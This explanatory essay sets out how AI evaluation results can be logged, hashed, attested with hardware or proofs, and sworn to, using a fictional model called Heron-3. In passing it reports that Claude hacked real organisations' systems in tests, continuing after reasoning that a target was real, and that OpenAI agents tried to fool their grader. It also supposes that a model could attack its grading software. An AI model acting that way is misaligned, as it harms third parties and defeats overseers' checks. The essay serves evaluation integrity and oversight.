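Anthropic's failure was simpler. A misconfiguration had left its test machines online although the prompt described them as offline. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments, knew the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the failure to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

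OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its transcripts on 23 July. Anthropic found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

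The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed (a "run" is what this text calls an attempt). Four of the six affected the same organisation. In all four, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real and carried on, which a record of only success or failure would not have shown.

Every attempt on a machine with an open connection departed from the specification, even if Claude never used the connection, so the six attempts are not a count of the departures. A supervisor who swore that the network was closed would have made a false statement in good faith. If someone had tried to open an outside page from the test machine before each run, the page would have loaded and revealed the fault. Anthropic says that careful checks of every path to the internet would have helped.

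The first review also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agent that the company used to search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of them, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had kept one list of every evaluation and where it ran, staff could have looked up all of Irregular's environments on the first day.

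Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. One contractor's mistake can therefore affect several developers' results, so the record of each run should identify who configured the machines.

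### Logging a departure and deciding on a rerun

Some evaluators already publish their departures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. It received four and reduced the scope of its assessment, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions. According to the standard, at least 20 days are often necessary. A reader who knows about the lost time can treat a low score with more caution.

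The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a protocol to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. An entry in a departure log needs the same information, plus the attempts affected, the time, and the names of the people who noticed the problem and decided what to do.

Suppose a server restarts with an old settings file during Heron-3's run and cuts off 20 attempts at 1 million tokens instead of the specified 2 million. All 20 fail, and the run ends with 76 successes in 400 attempts, a score of 19%. If all 20 would have succeeded with the full budget, the score would have been 96/400, or 24%, so the departure could have kept Heron-3 below the 20% threshold. If it had affected only three attempts, the score could not have exceeded 79/400, which is still below the threshold. The supervisor would have to list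 the departure in either case.

The specification allows only eight reruns, so the developer can't replace these 20 attempts and call the run conforming. It can publish the score with the departure and the range from 19% to 24%, or repeat the whole run and keep the records of both runs. A fault that affects every attempt, such as using the wrong checkpoint, leaves no useful range to calculate, so the developer has to repeat the whole run.

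A model that attacks its own test machine might crash it, and the harness could log this as a machine failure. If the developer then replaces that attempt, it discards evidence of the ability it is trying to measure. Even when there are few crashes, someone who hasn't seen the grader's mark should read the transcript of each crashed attempt before approving a replacement.

A departure can also expose an ambiguity in the specification, such as Heron-3's entry "Safeguards: Off". In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models ran without the classifiers that block misuse, but they still had their safety training. The company sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions that lack this training. If Heron-3 refuses a task with its classifiers off, nobody can tell from the word "Off" whether the run departed from the specification. The supervisor should record what was switched off and how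 often the model refused, and the developer should fix the wording in the next version.

### From one attempt to the published score

Attempt 212 is one of those that the grader fails over a stray quotation mark. The result passes through ten steps before publication:

1. The harness saves the raw log, which contains everything the model received and produced.
2. It adds metadata: the run number, the checkpoint's hash, the versions and settings, the token count, any error codes, and a time for every action.
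3. It computes a hash of the log and metadata together.
4. An outside timestamping service signs the hash with the current time, which proves that the file existed by then.
5. The storage system records everyone who opens or copies the file.
6. The flag-checking program rejects the answer. The harness saves what the program received, the rule it applied and its decision, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend.
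7. The supervisor reviews the exclusions. Attempt 212 finished normally, so it stays in.
8. A saved script counts 76 successes and 324 failures, with attempt 212 among the failures, and calculates 19%.
9. A reviewer removes hazardous details from the copy that outsiders will see, and logs each removal.
10. The developer publishes 19% with the run number.

An expert who doubts the score can trace these steps backwards from the failure in attempt 212 to the grader's input, where the quotation mark is visible. If the developer later decides that the program was wrong, it should add a new grading entry with its own date and leave the original in place, so that others can tell a correction from tampering.

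The raw log matters most, because the developer can use it to recreate nearly everything after the first two steps. Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before analysing their logs. That makes sense for a study of how models behave, but custody requires the developer to also keep the full collection, because the incomplete runs may be the ones in which something went wrong.

### How a hash chain works

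A separate hash for each file shows whether that file has changed, but someone could still remove the file and its hash together. A hash chain helps reveal such removals by making each hash depend on all the entries before it. The harness hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry, hashes the two together, and continues to the end of the log. In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where H is the hash function, eₙ is the nth entry and ‖ means "joined to".

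Here is the start of a log for Heron-3, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | What the harness hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Run 3 starts, network closed" | 7c1e |
| 2 | 7c1e + "Attempt 1: success" | a940 |
| 3 | a940 + "Attempt 2: failure" | 03bd |

If someone later changes the first attempt to a failure to lower the score, the second hash will no longer be a940. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so they all change too. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect.

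The developer could hide the change by recomputing the whole chain, which would take a computer seconds, so the chain is useful only if someone else holds a copy of a later hash. Heron-3's developer could send the latest hash to an outside body every hour. To check the log, that body would recompute the chain and compare the results with its copies. The developer could then rewrite undetected only the entries made since it last sent a hash.

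A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness made it, or that the harness recorded everything. In Anthropic's evaluations, the first entry could have read "network closed", and the chain would have preserved the error. It would also have preserved the falsified commands in OpenAI's transcripts.

The timestamps also can't show when the run began. They prove that the entries existed by a certain time, but the developer could have made them earlier and held them back. If the first entry includes an unpredictable public number, such as that day's national lottery result, nobody can have built the chain before the draw.

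Most importantly, a chain can't show that no other log exists. Every repeat of the evaluation would have its own flawless chain.

### Why every run needs a number

Suppose Heron-3's true success rate is 21%, just above the threshold. A run of 400 attempts has about a 29% chance of producing fewer than 80 successes. Over five runs, the probability that at least one falls short is 1 − 0.71⁵, or about 82%. The lowest of the five scores would average about 18.6%.

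(Repeating the run would help the developer less if Heron-3's success rate, like the reference model's, differed widely between tasks.)

A run register makes it harder to publish only the lowest score, because it gives every run a number at the start, including runs that someone later stops or discards. Heron-3's might read:

| Run | Model | Outcome | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reference model | Complete | 240 of 400 |
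| 2 | Heron-3 | Stopped: wrong checkpoint | 9 of 31 |
| 3 | Heron-3 | Complete, published | 76 of 400 |
| 4 | Reference model | Complete | 236 of 400 |

Run 2 was on track for 29% when someone stopped it, so an expert would want proof that the checkpoint was wrong. The hash logged at loading can provide that proof. Without the register, the expert wouldn't know to ask for it, just as defendants in Massachusetts could not ask about worksheets the state had withheld.

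A developer can select results without meaning to. If it sees Heron-3 score 21%, it may search the logs for a fault, find a real one and repeat the run. If it had seen 19%, it might not have looked. If the developer repeats every run that reaches the 20% threshold, but only once, the chance of publishing a score below 20% rises from 29% to about 50%, even if it has a good reason for each repeat. To avoid this, the developer should complete the same fault checks on every run, and decide whether to repeat it, before anyone sees the score.

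Repeated runs are useful if the developer reports them all. Pooling the five runs gives 2,000 attempts, and the chance that a model with a true rate of 21% scores below 20% falls to about 13%. Publishing only the highest of the five scores would put a model with a true rate of 19% at or above the threshold about 86% of the time. The specification should set the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

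A register kept by the developer can also be incomplete. An outside body could issue the run numbers, and the harness could be set not to start without one, but an engineer could still run the tasks on another copy of the harness. To check for unregistered runs, an auditor could use the developer's computing records to compare the tokens used on the test servers with the runs in the register, although a single extra run might go unnoticed at a large company.

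### Keeping hazardous logs

The transcript of a successful attack may show others how to repeat it. It can also contain trade secrets and other people's data. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript from its July incidents, but said it could not yet release the others because it had to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. Published logs could also end up in training data, and future models could learn the answers to the tasks from them.

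The developer should keep the full log encrypted, away from both the evaluation team and the people who decide on release. Two people could each hold part of the key, so that neither could open the log alone. Everyone else would work from redacted copies.

Removing even one word changes a file, so a redacted copy normally no longer matches the original hash. The harness can avoid this by adding a long random number to each message, hashing each message separately and putting the hashes in the chain. When a reviewer removes a message, its hash stays in the copy, so an outsider can still confirm that the remaining text is genuine and count the missing messages. Without the random numbers, someone could guess a short removed message, such as a password, and check the guess against the hash.

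The outsider still can't tell whether the missing messages matter. The developer might have removed recipes for an attack, or the refusals that explain a low score, so someone independent has to read the full version. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI let it publish no more than thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others and labeled them as such. METR also stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

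METR worked on similar terms with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Heron-3's developer could offer the same terms to a reader with the right security clearance, and let that reader choose which transcripts to open.

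Transcripts alone may not be enough to establish what happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of incidents to be able to interview staff and run the models themselves. A developer might reasonably refuse to give many people that much access to a dangerous model. But if it lets in only one organisation, the public has to rely on that organisation's judgement. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced how it drafted its report on OpenAI. Giving a second organisation access to a random sample of the same logs would at least show whether the two agreed.

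## What hardware and cryptography can attest without a witness

A hash chain preserves whatever the harness writes to the log, even if it is false. If someone at Heron-3's developer loaded an altered harness that recorded every tenth success as a failure, the chain would still be valid and the supervisor might never notice. Special hardware can show which software a computer loaded, and a cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, both without a person watching the run.

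### How a chip measures software

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it or change it unnoticed. The industry calls this way of processing data confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* reports that the Confidential Computing Consortium defines the term as protecting data while it is in use.

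When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and the software image it loads. These hashes, called "measurements", change if anyone edits even one line of the harness inside the image. The hardware signs the measurements with a secret key designed to stay on the chip, which produces a remote attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key, then compare the measurements with those of software they have already inspected.

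The enclave can add a little data to the signed statement, such as a public key it has just generated. A developer can then encrypt a model with that key, knowing that only this enclave can decrypt it.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer that won't reveal its model's weights and an auditor that won't reveal its questions. It works as follows:

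1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. A fresh enclave loads a published software image, generates a pair of keys, and issues a signed statement of its measurements and public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and the measurements.
4. The developer encrypts the model for that enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test.
5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test in a sandbox and calculates one overall result.
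6. The enclave signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, code and data to the result, publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

The signature should cover the evaluation result. *Attestable Audits* describes it that way, but the paper's pseudocode signs only the hashes, which would let someone publish a different score beside a genuine signature.

The protocol can also cover deployment. A second enclave serves the model to users and starts only if the weights match the audited hash. Users would then know that the company hadn't tested one checkpoint and released another.

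For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors and not on GPUs, the chips that normally run large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and quantised it to 4 bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The accuracy figures below are for the knowledge benchmark:

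| | Enclave, 4-bit | Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Most of the slowdown came from running without a GPU. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine that cost twice as much per hour. Schnabl and colleagues say their prototype cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that ratio matches their run without the enclave. The run with the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference at the prices they give.

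Heron-3's run could use 800 million tokens. At 1.84 tokens a second, one such enclave would take nearly 14 years to generate them. A 4-bit copy would also depart from the specification, which requires 16-bit weights. In the protocol's optional first step, an enclave makes the smaller copy and signs a record of which model it came from, but that record doesn't show that the copy is as capable as the original.

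### Confidential computing for large models

Newer GPUs have removed most of these obstacles. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that confidential GPUs did not work together, which ruled out models too large for one chip. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters across several GPUs in one server. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. The processor and the GPUs each supply an attestation, and a GPU releases its encryption keys only after all the attestations have been verified.

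Those are the results for a well-configured server. Poor settings raised the loss to 30–40%. The loss was about 14% when the model wrote only 256 tokens for every 1,024 it read. A hacking agent that reads long tool outputs and writes short commands might be closer to that case. On a single older GPU, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that responses took about 21–30% longer. A developer could accept even these slowdowns for a test that informs a release decision.

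Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. They measured speed on only one server and took the security as given. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin platform extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs, but the description of a June talk on NVIDIA's technology at CC Summit (2026) still lists attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system as a challenge.

Evaluators have started to use GPU enclaves. Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" pilot in August, in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, from OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the software, reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.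 OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot, involving staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic, that ran a biology dataset on an open model. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports that CAISI has also agreed to research such methods with OpenMined.

### Proving a score with mathematics

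A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. It works because checking a calculation can take far less effort than repeating it. Suppose a computer returns Y as the product of W and X, two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether Yr equals W(Xr), which takes about three million. If the numbers in r are drawn from a large enough range, a wrong Y will almost never pass.

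This simple check requires the checker to see W, which might be the model's secret weights. Proof systems for AI models apply similar random checks to cryptographic commitments, which fix the values without revealing them.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations. The developer converts the model into a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps and publishes a hash of the weights. It runs the test as usual, then proves, for each item, that a model with that hash produced the output. It can publish all these proofs and let readers work out the score, or add a proof that covers the marking and reveals only the score. For a language model, the developer needs a proof for every token generated, although computers can produce these in parallel.

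These proofs are still very slow. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, took 1,256 seconds (about 21 minutes) to prove a full calculation by a 1.1-billion-parameter model limited to eight tokens of text. Checking the proof took 18 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, proved an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model in 388 seconds.

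For a model with 70 billion parameters, Lim and Yong divided the calculation into 163 parts and proved five of them, which took 1,259 seconds. They always prove the first and last parts and choose the other three at random from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 parts is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or about 1.9%. The developer must commit to the whole calculation before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it can keep altering a false part until the sample misses it, and on a small model each try took about 12.5 milliseconds.

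The proof covers a copy of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, not the original. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, the copy's top choice for the next token matched the original's about 85% of the time, so a sound proof about the copy could be a poor guide to the original. The prototype is also not yet zero-knowledge, because its proofs may reveal something about the weights.

*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, one after another, and is probably too high. One pass over the finished text could check all its tokens at once, and in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens raised the proving time by a factor of only about 1.8. But each of Heron-3's attempts may use 2 million tokens, and nobody appears to have proved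 a text close to that length.

*NanoZK* (2026) suggests using proofs that take minutes for regulatory attestation. Proving a short multiple-choice test on a small model this way might already be practical. For a long hacking test, Heron-3's developer would have to use an enclave.

### What cloud vendors sign

Commercial evaluation services offer neither method. Ansari's September 2026 survey found that the services from AWS Bedrock, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI did not cryptographically sign their results, so customers had to trust the reports they received. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November.

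The survey relied on vendors' documentation from May and covered services for customers, not the developers' internal tests. It found no vendor offering enclave-attested answers through its ordinary API, even though Google and Amazon rent out enclaves. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology, and thinks vendors could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. He expects the category that includes zero-knowledge proofs to need roughly five to ten years of research.

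### Which statements still need a person

The supervisor of an enclave-based run would have less to swear to from memory or from the developer's own files:

| Statement in the affidavit | Hardware's role | What a person must still establish |
|---|---|---|
| The run used this checkpoint | Replaces the witness | Whether the company will release the same one |
| It used this harness, grader and task set | Replaces the witness | Whether they work properly |
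| The score follows from the graded attempts | Replaces the witness | Whether the grader's marks are right |
| The test machines were offline | Supports the witness | What they could reach in practice |
| The report covers every run | Supports the witness | Whether anyone ran the test elsewhere |
| Human graders gave these marks | Supports the witness | Whether they marked carefully |
| The operators were competent | Does not help | Their training and test results |
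| The elicitation was adequate | Does not help | Whether the team tried hard enough |

An enclave alone can't show that the report covers every run, because it keeps nothing after it shuts down. TikTok promotes its enclave system, ManaTEE, as a way to assure others that nobody faked, modified or cherry-picked the results. The enclave guards against faking and modification, but someone has to count the runs to rule out cherry-picking.

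An outside auditor could count the runs under the Attestable Audits protocol. Each enclave has a new key, so the auditor must encrypt the test again for every run and can number the runs in a register. If the developer kept an unwelcome result out of the public log, the auditor would see a numbered run without a score. A real system would also need protection against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues leave out of their description. The count is reliable only if the developer has no other copy of the tasks to rehearse on.

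Hardware might give outside experts better access to a model, though it cannot make up for poor elicitation. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let experts study signals from a model's internal computations without receiving the weights. They could search those signals for suppressed abilities, but they would still have to decide what the signals meant.

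### Live tools and human graders

Multiple-choice tests suit an enclave because the model, questions and grader all fit inside it. In Heron-3's test, the model sends commands to other machines and reads their responses. To attest the whole test, the developer would need to run those target machines in enclaves too. If the developer attests only the model and harness, the signed record will show that a target returned an error but not whether the target was broken.

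The same problem affects network access. An enclave could have validly signed Anthropic's mistaken prompt while the test machines stayed online.

A model that is good at hacking may attack the software that grades it. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's agents tried to fool their grader in July. The enclave's measurements describe what it loaded at the start, so they stay the same if the model later breaks out of its sandbox and changes the score. The developer should therefore keep the grading and signing software in a different enclave from the one where the model runs its commands.

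Ansari notes that Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning, and that Google also signs tool calls. When a customer sends the text back, the signatures let the company's own API confirm that nobody has altered it. Outsiders can't verify the signatures independently. If they could, an evaluator could show that a command came from the model and not from an operator.

If humans grade the answers, an enclave could record which account entered each mark and when. But the graders have to read the answers, and so does anyone looking for refusals or grading errors. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, only the overall result leaves the enclave, so nobody using it could have found the stray quotation marks that made Heron-3's grader reject correct flags. The developer should have the enclave export an encrypted log and include the log's hash in the signed record, so that someone with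 clearance can read the log later.

### Whom the reader still has to trust

Readers have to trust the chip maker, which could misuse its signing keys to vouch for software that never ran. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, including by interfering with how a machine addresses its memory. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon supplied both the hardware and the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on different makers' hardware so that readers can choose which signature to trust. However, every extra platform is another place where the weights or the test could leak.

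The risk is greater when the developer keeps the machine in its own building. Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the dependence on a chip maker, but some need starting parameters from a trusted source, because whoever generates the parameters may be able to forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated theirs locally for testing.

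Readers also have to trust whoever built the software, because a measurement is only a hash and means little unless someone knows which source code produced the image. Schnabl and colleagues would publish the image and the build scripts so that anyone could rebuild it and compare the result. If the test is secret, the public has to rely on the auditor and regulator who approved it. If someone later finds a flaw in one version of the image, they can search the public log for its measurement and find every result that used it.

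Finally, hardware attestation can't show why someone chose a particular test or set such a small token budget, so a person still has to answer for the specification.

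## Drafting and signing the statement

Once the records of Heron-3's run are complete, the technical supervisor has to turn them into a few pages that a regulator or court could rely on. A signature proves very little unless the signer saw the events or can name the records they read, has a duty to tell the truth, faces a penalty for lying, and can be questioned. American law has detailed rules on these conditions, which are useful for drafting even where they don't strictly apply.

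### Signing under penalty of perjury

An affidavit requires an official to administer an oath. The United States Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury* (2011), usually cited as 28 U.S.C. 1746, allows a simpler alternative. The signer writes that the contents are true under penalty of perjury, then signs and dates the document. Someone signing abroad must add that they make the declaration under the laws of the United States.

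The section applies only where a federal law, or a rule or order made under one, requires or permits sworn proof. If Heron-3's developer only posted a declaration on its website, the words "under penalty of perjury" might have no legal effect. Filing the declaration in a federal proceeding, or with an agency whose rules accept one, would avoid the problem. A declaration can support a perjury charge even if nothing required the original statement to be sworn, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, a page from an archived manual for prosecutors.

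Perjury is also limited to material statements that the signer doesn't believe, so it covers neither honest mistakes nor misleading truths. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had had one, but didn't mention that he had had one himself. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have asked a follow-up question. Nobody can interrupt a written statement with a follow-up question, so its wording has to rule out claims that are true but misleading.

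### Certifying the logs

Most of the supervisor's evidence is in files. Under Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a written certificate can authenticate some kinds of record without a live witness, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect them:

| Part of the rule | What the certificate covers | Example from Heron-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | Records that an organisation regularly makes and keeps, written at or near the time by someone with knowledge | Run register, calibration worksheets |
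| 902(13) | Output of an electronic system that produces an accurate result | Harness log |
| 902(14) | A copy of electronic data, usually checked by comparing hashes | The copy of the log that the court receives |

The last two certificates establish only that the harness produced the log and that the copy is exact, not that the log's entries are true.

Courts are also wary of business records prepared with a lawsuit in mind, so a log the harness writes on every run is safer than a summary an employee writes after a regulator's letter arrives.

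### Questioning the person who did the work

A defendant in an American criminal trial has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this right to laboratory reports in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had used three certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine, and laboratory analysts had sworn to them before a notary six days after the tests. The court held that the certificates were affidavits and that the defendant was entitled to question the analysts. The state argued that neutral scientific testing deserved an exception, but the court refused because the right guarantees cross-examination however reliable a judge thinks the evidence is.

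Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a blood-alcohol certificate in which an analyst, Curtis Caylor, had certified a reading of 0.21. By the trial, his laboratory had put him on unpaid leave without saying why, and prosecutors called a colleague who had not seen the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted this, reasoning that Caylor had only copied a number from a machine. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because Caylor had also certified that the sample arrived sealed, that its number matched the report and that he followed the procedure. Even leaving the "remarks" section blank was a claim, because he was supposed to note anything there that might affect the result. An empty list of departures would be the same kind of claim about Heron-3's run.

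The U.S. Supreme Court case most relevant to a technical supervisor is *Smith v. Arizona* (2024). Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs and then left the laboratory, so her colleague Greggory Longoni read her notes and gave his own opinion in court. When asked whether she had run a blank to rule out contamination, he replied, "According to the notes, yes." The Supreme Court held that his opinion was only as good as her notes, and that he had become her "mouthpiece". The defendant had a right to question Rast if she had written the notes mainly for use in court, and the Supreme Court left Arizona's courts to decide whether she had.

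A supervisor who has only read the operators' notes is in Longoni's position. The U.S. Supreme Court said Longoni could still have described how the laboratory usually worked, or answered hypothetical questions. Heron-3's supervisor should get short declarations about the events themselves from the people who were there, such as the engineer who stopped run 2.

Routine records are easier to use. *Melendez-Diaz* suggested that equipment maintenance records may not trigger the right, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied this to breath testing in *Commonwealth v. Zeininger* (2011). The technicians didn't have to testify because they had certified the instrument as part of a yearly programme, two months before Zeininger's arrest and with no particular driver in mind. A court might treat Heron-3's calibration records the same way. But the office that employed those technicians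 later withheld hundreds of failed worksheets, which is a good reason to make technicians available for questions even when the Constitution doesn't require it.

Only people accused of crimes have the right, so it does not extend to a regulator deciding whether to allow Heron-3's release, to customers, or to the public. In a civil lawsuit, each side can question the other's witnesses under oath before trial. Agencies with subpoena powers can do something similar, and an outside customer can ask for the right in a contract. Under the Texas Transportation Code, a breath-test affidavit replaces the supervisor's appearance. For AI evaluations, a better rule might give readers 14 days after receiving the statement to demand that the signer answer questions.

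### Who should sign

The developer's evaluation lead knows the most about the run and can answer questions about it. But the developer pays the lead's salary, and the lead may own shares that would lose value if Heron-3 failed the test.

An outside evaluator has less to gain from the release, but one with only API access to Heron-3 can't hash its weights and has no direct knowledge of any tests the developer ran before inviting them in.

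A senior executive can order staff to hand over records and can delay a release. But the executive would be repeating what other people said about the details of the run, as Longoni did.

In drug-safety testing, different people sign for different things. The Good Laboratory Practice rules (21 CFR Part 58), which the US Food and Drug Administration applies to laboratory and animal studies, make one scientist the "study director", who is responsible for the conduct of the whole study and signs and dates the final report. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in that study, inspects the work and keeps a master list of all the laboratory's studies. The unit signs a separate statement giving the dates of its inspections and of its reports to management and the study director, but it doesn't have to vouch for the study director's conclusions.

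For Heron-3, the technical supervisor would take the study director's role and sign for the run. Someone who had no role in the run would keep the run register and sign for the inspections. An executive would attest only to what an executive can know, which is that the company gave both signers all the records they asked for and will release the tested checkpoint.

### A model statement

The technical supervisor's statement might read as follows. Its signer, Nadia Kerr, is as fictional as the model.

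1. I am the technical supervisor for this evaluation, and I am responsible for the harness, the operators and the records. The developer of Heron-3 employs me, and I own shares in it. (Exhibit A: my appointment and training)
2. I watched the operator load the checkpoint for run 3. For everything else I rely on the exhibits, which I have read, and on the operators' own declarations. I read the transcripts of 60 attempts, chosen at random. (Exhibit B: operators' declarations; list of transcripts)
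3. Version 1.0 of the specification, dated 3 March, governed the run. An outside body received its hash that day, before any run began. (Exhibit C: specification and receipt)
4. The hash that the harness logged for run 3 is the hash in the specification. (Exhibit D: loading log)
5. Before the run, scripts containing the answers passed all 40 tasks, and an agent that did nothing failed them all. A test connection to an outside web page failed on every test machine. The reference model succeeded in 240 of 400 attempts before the run and 236 of 400 after it. (Exhibit E: calibration record)
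6. Exhibit F names everyone who configured, ran or graded the test. Each of them had current authorisation for that work. (Exhibit F: training and authorisation files)
7. The register lists four runs, two of them on Heron-3. An engineer stopped run 2 after 31 attempts, with 9 successes, because it used the wrong checkpoint. I asked everyone named in Exhibit F about other runs and compared the register with the test servers' token records. I found none. (Exhibit G: run register and token records)
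8. A server cut off 20 attempts at 1 million tokens instead of 2 million, and all 20 count as failures. Had they all succeeded, the score would have been 24%. I know of no other departure. (Exhibit H: departure log)
9. The grader marked 76 of 400 attempts as successes, a score of 19%. The specified threshold is 20%. I reran the scoring script on the saved marks and got the same score. (Exhibit I: marks and script)
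10. A person marked 100 of the attempts without seeing the grader's marks. The grader had rejected six correct answers and accepted two forbidden shortcuts. Correcting for such errors gives an estimated score of about 23%. (Exhibit J: comparison of marks)
11. The hash of the stored log matches the one that the outside body received when the run ended. (Exhibit K: hashes and timestamps)
12. I do not claim that these tasks measure all of Heron-3's hacking ability, that the operators brought out the best it can do, that 20% is the right threshold, or that the model is safe to release.
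13. I will answer questions about this statement, and will correct it in writing if I learn that any part is wrong.

I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. Executed on 24 March 2026. [Signature]

The developer might want to leave out paragraphs 8 and 10, since they undermine the reassuring score in paragraph 9. The remaining sentences would all be true, apart from the reference to departures, and after *Bronston* it would be hard to convict Kerr of perjury for signing them. Whoever relies on such statements should therefore specify the required paragraphs in advance.

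Paragraph 7 is the hardest to swear to, because Kerr can't prove that nobody ran the test elsewhere. She instead swears to the search she made, which included asking the operators. If she never asked them, they can say so and prove her statement false.

Paragraph 12 protects Kerr, but it also stops the developer from using her oath to support claims she didn't make.

### Three sentences to rewrite

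Company drafts often contain sentences that sound stronger than Kerr's and commit the signer to less, or to something nobody could know:

| Draft | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "We conducted the evaluation in line with industry best practice." | Nobody could prove it false, because no agreed list of practices exists | "Run 3 followed version 1.0 of the specification, except for the departures in Exhibit H." |
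| "The test machines had no internet access." | The signer may believe it and be wrong, as Anthropic and Irregular were | "A test connection to an outside web page failed on every machine before the run." |
| "Heron-3 lacks dangerous hacking capabilities." | It is a conclusion about the model, which a record of the run can't prove | "The grader marked 76 of Heron-3's 400 attempts as successes." |

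The repaired sentences cover less than the originals. A failed connection to one web page doesn't rule out every route to the internet, but a reader can see exactly what Kerr checked and ask why she didn't check more.

### What AI laws attach to these statements

In 2024 the California Legislature considered a version of SB 1047 that would have required developers of the largest models to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, with a signature from the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The bill's author removed the perjury penalty that August, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The certifications became "statements of compliance" addressed to the Attorney General, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The governor then vetoed the bill.

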